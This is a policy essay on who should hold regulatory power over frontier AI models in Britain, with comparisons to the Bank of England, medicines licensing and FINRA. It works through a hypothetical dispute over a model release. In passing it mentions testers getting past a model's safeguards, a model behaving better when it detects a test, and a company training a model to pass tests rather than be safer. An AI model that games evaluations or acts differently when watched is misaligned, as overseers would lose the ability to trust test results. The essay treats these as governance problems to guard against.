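Britain's factory inspectors could write binding rules for mills from 1833 until 1844, when Parliament took that power back. Parliament had created the inspectorate because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. It began with four inspectors for thousands of mills, and Narayan (2026) praised it in an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*.

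The minister's job in testing is to obtain the legal right of access and the money, and then not to intervene until the results are ready. Incident investigations need even more protection, because the minister's own decisions may have contributed to the accident. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch is part of the Department for Transport, but its inspectors run their own investigations and publish the findings, and their legal purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. An AI investigation team could work inside a department on the same terms. It would most need that independence when investigating an incident at AISI.

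Dealing with other countries is political work that depends on technical advice. On 30 November Andy Burnham gave MPs four principles for Britain's year in the G20 presidency: human control at every level, transparency, independent verification of developers' safety work, and AI for good. According to the transcript in Byrne, he suggested that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies. He decides whether to ask other governments for this, but before negotiating he would need AISI to tell him whether an outsider inside a company could really check its claims.

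### Interest rates and medicines

The British government already divides decisions this way. The chancellor sets the Bank of England's inflation target, which has been 2% since 2003, and a nine-member committee votes on interest rates. Four of its members are outsiders whom the chancellor appoints, and a Treasury representative attends without a vote. If inflation is more than one percentage point away from the target, the governor has to explain why in an open letter to the chancellor.

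The Bank of England Act 1998 also lets the Treasury give the Bank orders on monetary policy in extreme economic circumstances, after consulting the governor. An order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of parliament approve it, and after three months in any case. No government appears to have used this reserve power, even when inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022. The power still makes responsibility clearer, because a chancellor who thinks a decision is disastrous cannot claim to have been powerless to change it.

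The comparison with AI is weakest on measurement. The Office for National Statistics, which is separate from both the Bank and the Treasury, publishes the inflation rate every month, so anyone can see whether the committee has missed its target. No such figure exists for the danger from frontier models, so an authority that had been too lax for three years might have the same clean record as a careful one. The committee can also easily change a wrong interest rate at its next meeting, while nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

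The Bank's Financial Policy Committee is a closer match. It looks for threats to the whole financial system, so, like an AI safety regulator, it has to guard against rare disasters without a single numerical target. The Treasury decides, with parliament's approval, which powers the committee may use over banks. The committee decides when to use most of them and publishes its reasons. An AI safety authority could have a similar list of powers, which ministers could extend as models changed.

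Medicines licensing has a similar division, although in law the minister makes the decision. The Human Medicines Regulations 2012 make the health secretary part of the licensing authority. In practice the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, an executive agency of the health department, assesses each medicine and issues the licence in the minister's name, as the Carltona principle allows. Its assessors must consult a committee of outside experts before they refuse a licence on grounds of safety, quality or effectiveness. In December 2020 the agency recommended the first Covid vaccine for use, and the government accepted.

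This arrangement depends more on custom than on law. In the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also belongs to a department with a political head, the custom broke down in 2011. The FDA had concluded that a morning-after pill was safe to sell without prescription to girls of any age. Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, overruled it, which no health secretary had publicly done before. A presidential election was a year away. In 2013 a federal judge found that Sebelius's reasons had been political and ordered the government to allow the sales. The judge could review her order because it was public. If she had quietly persuaded the FDA to reach a different conclusion, the decision would have been much harder to challenge.

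Britain has a separate body, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), to judge whether the health service should pay for a medicine. For years it normally approved treatments costing up to £20,000 to £30,000 for each extra year of healthy life. In December 2025 ministers agreed to raise the range to £25,000 to £35,000 as part of a deal with the United States over drug prices and tariffs. A threshold that ministers control is therefore open to foreign pressure, which matters for AI because most of the leading companies are American. But the change was public and applied to every company's medicines.

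### Who holds which power now

The UK, the European Union and the United States have given public bodies very different powers over frontier models.

| Power | UK | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the acceptable level of risk | Nobody; companies choose their own | Companies propose it, and the European Commission can find it inadequate | No federal body; companies choose their own |
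| Obtain access to models | AISI, by agreement | The Commission, by legal order | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the commerce department, by agreement |
| Demand incident reports | Nobody | The Commission | State officials in California |
| Stop or withdraw a model | Nobody, if the danger comes from the model itself | The Commission | No federal body has a power designed for this |

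In its 2024 election manifesto, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and the new government repeated the aim in its first legislative programme. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that a bill would turn companies' voluntary agreements on testing into legal duties and make AISI an arm's-length body. Newspapers reported a few months later that ministers were holding the bill back to stay in step with the Trump administration, and it never appeared.

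The EU has gone furthest. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

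These powers are limited in a dispute shortly before release, because the act does not make companies wait for the Commission's approval and exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. No elected politician has decided how much risk Europeans should accept. Instead, each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and the AI Office can object if they are too weak.

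The EU's AI Office closely resembles a regulator inside a ministry. It is part of the European Commission department that also promotes Europe's digital industry, and a politically appointed commissioner is responsible for both. The European Parliament can dismiss the Commission only as a whole, so voters have less control over that commissioner than British voters have over a minister.

The US Congress has not passed a law setting safety standards for frontier models. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days. Federal testers work with companies by agreement, as AISI does.

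The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly concerns essential services such as hospitals and energy suppliers, may soon give Britain a limited power. The changes Narayan was considering in October could cover loss of control over autonomous systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). On 19 October the government tabled an amendment which, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, was meant to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the details to follow in regulations after consultation.

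Critics read the amendment much more broadly. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) argued that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refused. On her reading, the bill could cover a developer because an energy company used its model, which would make the developer a critical supplier. A narrower reading is that the clause protects essential services and gives no general power over models. The regulations will probably settle how far the clause reaches, and MPs can normally accept or reject regulations but not amend them.

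Smith's complaint about scrutiny is fair, because the government introduced the clause at the last stage when peers could make substantial changes. MPs had one further chance on 24 November, when the Commons considered the Lords' amendments, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even on the broad reading, the clause would apply to a model through its use in essential services, so it would be a poor way to deal with a model that could help somebody make a virus at home.

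Ministers have so far rejected a wider law. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC in December that such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models and was not something one country could pass alone (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Companies do sometimes hold models back. Smith cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that they had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU.

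Those figures support Reynolds only modestly. Britain had no AI law, so an AI law cannot explain its 7%. If the AI Act caused all of the remaining difference, it would account for four releases in every hundred. Data protection and competition law probably explain part of that difference, although it may grow now that the Commission can impose fines. Reynolds has a stronger point about size, because a company has more to lose by leaving a market of 450 million people than one of about 70 million.

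Burnham, however, told MPs that he had spoken directly to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the AI world had told him intervention was needed. But they may have meant international rules that would bind their competitors too, which is also what Burnham wants from the G20. A company could want such rules and still avoid a country that acted alone.

### Proposals for a new arrangement

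The most detailed British proposal is *Guardrails for growth*, by the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. It recommended a new regulator separate from AISI. The government would decide how much risk society should accept and answer to parliament for those decisions. The committee argued that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents or any action when a company and public testers disagree about safety.

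Most of the committee's ten gaps are legal powers that nobody in Britain has, including powers to obtain access to models, safety evidence before release and incident reports, and to halt a model. The committee also wants controls on how companies use models internally before release, which a regulator that acted only at release would miss. Internal use matters more as companies use AI to build their next models, a practice that AISI told Burnham was already speeding up development.

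Keeping the regulator separate from AISI would protect the cooperation AISI depends on, since companies may be franker with researchers who cannot punish them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described AISI as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew. But the two bodies would compete for the same few specialists, and the regulator would have to rely on AISI's tests or repeat them. Companies could also be less open with AISI once they knew that the results would go to the regulator.

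ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, would instead make AISI an independent regulator under a government department. The people who found a danger could then act on it. The regulator's independence would depend on who appointed its head and set its budget. The regulator would need many more lawyers and investigators, and might lose researchers who had joined to study models.

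The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former prime minister, agrees with ControlAI that AISI should be more independent but does not want it to be a regulator. Independence would protect its findings from ministers, and companies would have less reason to treat its testers as opponents if it did not regulate them. This arrangement suits a government that mainly wants trustworthy advice. But if AISI found a dangerous model a few days before release, someone else would need the power to stop the release.

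The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses of parliament, considered AI regulation in terms of people's rights to privacy, equal treatment and redress. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that it wanted an oversight body with real powers over the whole AI supply chain. Such a body would cover recruitment software as well as frontier models. The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) treats the fragmentation of existing regulators as part of the problem. A broad remit would help with that, but thousands of ordinary complaints could take staff away from work on the few very dangerous models.

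In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a full ministry. Their bill to ban superintelligent AI, announced in September (Irwin 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*), would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The president could presumably dismiss the department's head, but since *Trump v. Slaughter* could probably dismiss an AI commission's members too. The department would have less discretion than most regulators, because Congress itself would make the main value judgement by banning a whole class of systems. But the statute would have to define that class, and Congress would be slow to correct a bad definition.

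Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, wants an industry-standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that American stockbrokers have to join. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects and fines them, and is funded by their fees. The government's Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and hears appeals. An AI version could pay industry salaries and change its tests without waiting for a legislature.

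FINRA's model suits frontier AI less well than stockbroking, because FINRA has more than three thousand member firms, none of which pays for much of its budget. A body for frontier AI might have fewer than ten important members, and each could threaten to withhold staff, fees or cooperation. American courts may also limit what a private regulator can do. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm until the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. An AI standards body would probably face the same objection if it tried to keep a company's model off the market, so a public official would still have to be responsible for the order.

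### A disagreement five days before release

Voluntary cooperation fails most clearly when a company and public testers disagree. Suppose a company called Calder plans to release a model on Monday. It has tried 1,000 times to get the model to help attack a hospital network, and the model refused every time. On the Wednesday before, government testers report that they got past its safeguards in 4 of 50 attempts, each lasting a day. Calder says it fixed the weakness that afternoon, but the testers want four more weeks to check. Calder says each week of delay will cost it £30 million, and a group of hospitals wants to start using the model immediately to find holes in its own defences.

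Both sets of results can be correct. With no failures in 1,000 independent attempts, Calder can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.3% (by a statistical rule of thumb, three divided by the number of attempts). But that rate applies to the short, ordinary requests it used. The government's testers measured what skilled people can do with a whole day, and found a failure rate of 8%. Much of the dispute is therefore about which kind of attacker the rules should guard against, which is partly a value judgement.

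In the ministry version, the law lets the minister stop a model but gives little guidance on when to do so. The testers' finding goes through the heads of their division and reaches her on Thursday with a recommendation to delay the release. Meanwhile, the business secretary has heard from Calder, which is considering a site in Britain for a data centre. The minister could sign an order within the hour, faster than any commission could meet. If she does, she will have to defend it in the Commons on Monday to MPs who want to know why hospitals cannot have the model.

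She could also do nothing, and Calder would release the model on schedule. This is the greatest weakness of the ministry version. There would be no order for a court to review or for MPs to discuss, and if something went wrong, the minister could say that she had still been considering the advice. The law could prevent this by requiring her to sign a decision to delay or allow the release whenever the chief scientist recommends a delay, with the recommendation published beside it.

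An independent commission would handle the evidence better. Suppose it has five members, several with technical training, who question both sides on Thursday. They understand why 1,000 refusals do not disprove the testers' finding. Fair procedure normally requires the commission to give Calder time to respond, perhaps two weeks, before a final order. The model would be on sale before that hearing, so the commission also needs the power to make temporary orders. With that power, it votes three to two on Friday to hold the model for 28 days, and publishes its reasons and the dissent.

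The two dissenters accept the testers' figures but think the benefit to hospitals outweighs the danger. Neither they nor the three commissioners who outvoted them were elected to make that judgement. When MPs ask the minister about the decision, she can truthfully answer that she had no part in it. The commission's chair can explain the vote to a select committee, but MPs cannot easily reverse it. Calder's best chance of influence is to wait for the next vacancy on the commission and lobby the government over who fills it.

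In the split design, the minister has already made the main value judgement. In January, with parliament's approval, she published a threshold that bars companies from releasing a model if a skilled team can get past its safeguards in more than 1% of day-long attempts. The testers succeeded in 4 of 50 attempts, which would happen only about once in 600 times if the true rate were 1%. The head of the authority therefore has to order a pause, and does so on Wednesday evening. Calder can appeal to a tribunal, which can examine whether the testers did their work properly but cannot change the threshold.

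The four weeks also depend on the threshold. To be 95% confident that attacks on the repaired model succeed less than 1% of the time, the testers need about 300 attempts with no successes, which 15 testers can make in 20 working days. If the minister had chosen 0.1%, the same team would need 3,000 attempts and about 40 weeks. A stricter threshold takes more time and money, and officials should tell the minister how much more before she chooses one. Automated attacks would make testing faster, if the authority could show that they worked as well as attacks by skilled people.

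The minister can still direct the authority in exceptional cases. The hospitals persuade her, and on Friday she orders the authority to let their security teams use the model under supervision while testing continues. She has to publish the direction with her reasons and a summary of the testers' findings, and it lapses after 28 days unless the Commons approves it. She could also direct a full release. The Commons vote is a weak barrier because a government with a large majority would probably win it. Having to put her name to a published document that includes the 8% figure would deter her more.

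The table compares how the three designs would perform in Calder's case.

| | Ministry | Independent commission | Split design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours, if the minister wants to act | Days with a temporary power, weeks without one | Hours, because the threshold triggers the pause |
| Answerability | One minister, who may blame her advisers | A chair who can explain but whom voters cannot remove | The minister for the threshold and any direction, the head of the authority for the finding |
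| Expertise | Specialists advise, and a non-specialist weighs their advice | Specialists decide, including on questions of value | Specialists make the finding and the minister settles the value questions |
| Resistance to pressure | Weak, because one private meeting may be enough | Strong in the individual case, weaker over appointments and budgets | Strong in the individual case, weaker when the minister sets the threshold |

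The split design seems the best of the three for this case, but the case suits it because the minister had foreseen the danger and testers could measure it. If testers had instead found signs that the model behaved better when it detected a test, no published threshold would have applied, and a rule that allowed a pause only above a threshold would have let the model through. The head of the authority would also need the power to hold a model for perhaps 28 days over a danger nobody had foreseen. Within that time, the minister would have to publish a new threshold or let the release go ahead.

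Thresholds also shift the pressure to measurement. If a 1% threshold decides whether a product worth billions goes on sale, Calder will argue over whether a half-finished attack counts as a success, and may train its next model to pass the test rather than to be safer. The authority should define a success before it sees any results, and should keep some tests secret. The minister could still loosen the threshold from 1% to 10% on Thursday night and say truthfully that the change applied to every company. The law could prevent this by never applying a new threshold to a model already under test.

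If Calder wanted to publish the model's weights, having the direction lapse after 28 days would be useless, because thousands of people could have copied them by then. For such releases, the Commons should have to approve the minister's direction before it takes effect. An order to delay a release is much easier to undo, so it can take effect before the Commons approves it.

Calder might also release the model in the United States on Monday and leave Britain out. British hospitals would lose a useful tool, while criminals abroad could use the model to attack them. This is the strongest form of Reynolds's objection, and it applies to a minister's order as much as to a commission's. An order would protect Britain much better if the EU, whose market Calder could hardly abandon, acted on the same findings. The European Commission already has the power to restrict the model once it goes on sale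 in the EU, but the British testers could share their findings only if their agreement with Calder, or a law that replaced it, allowed them to.
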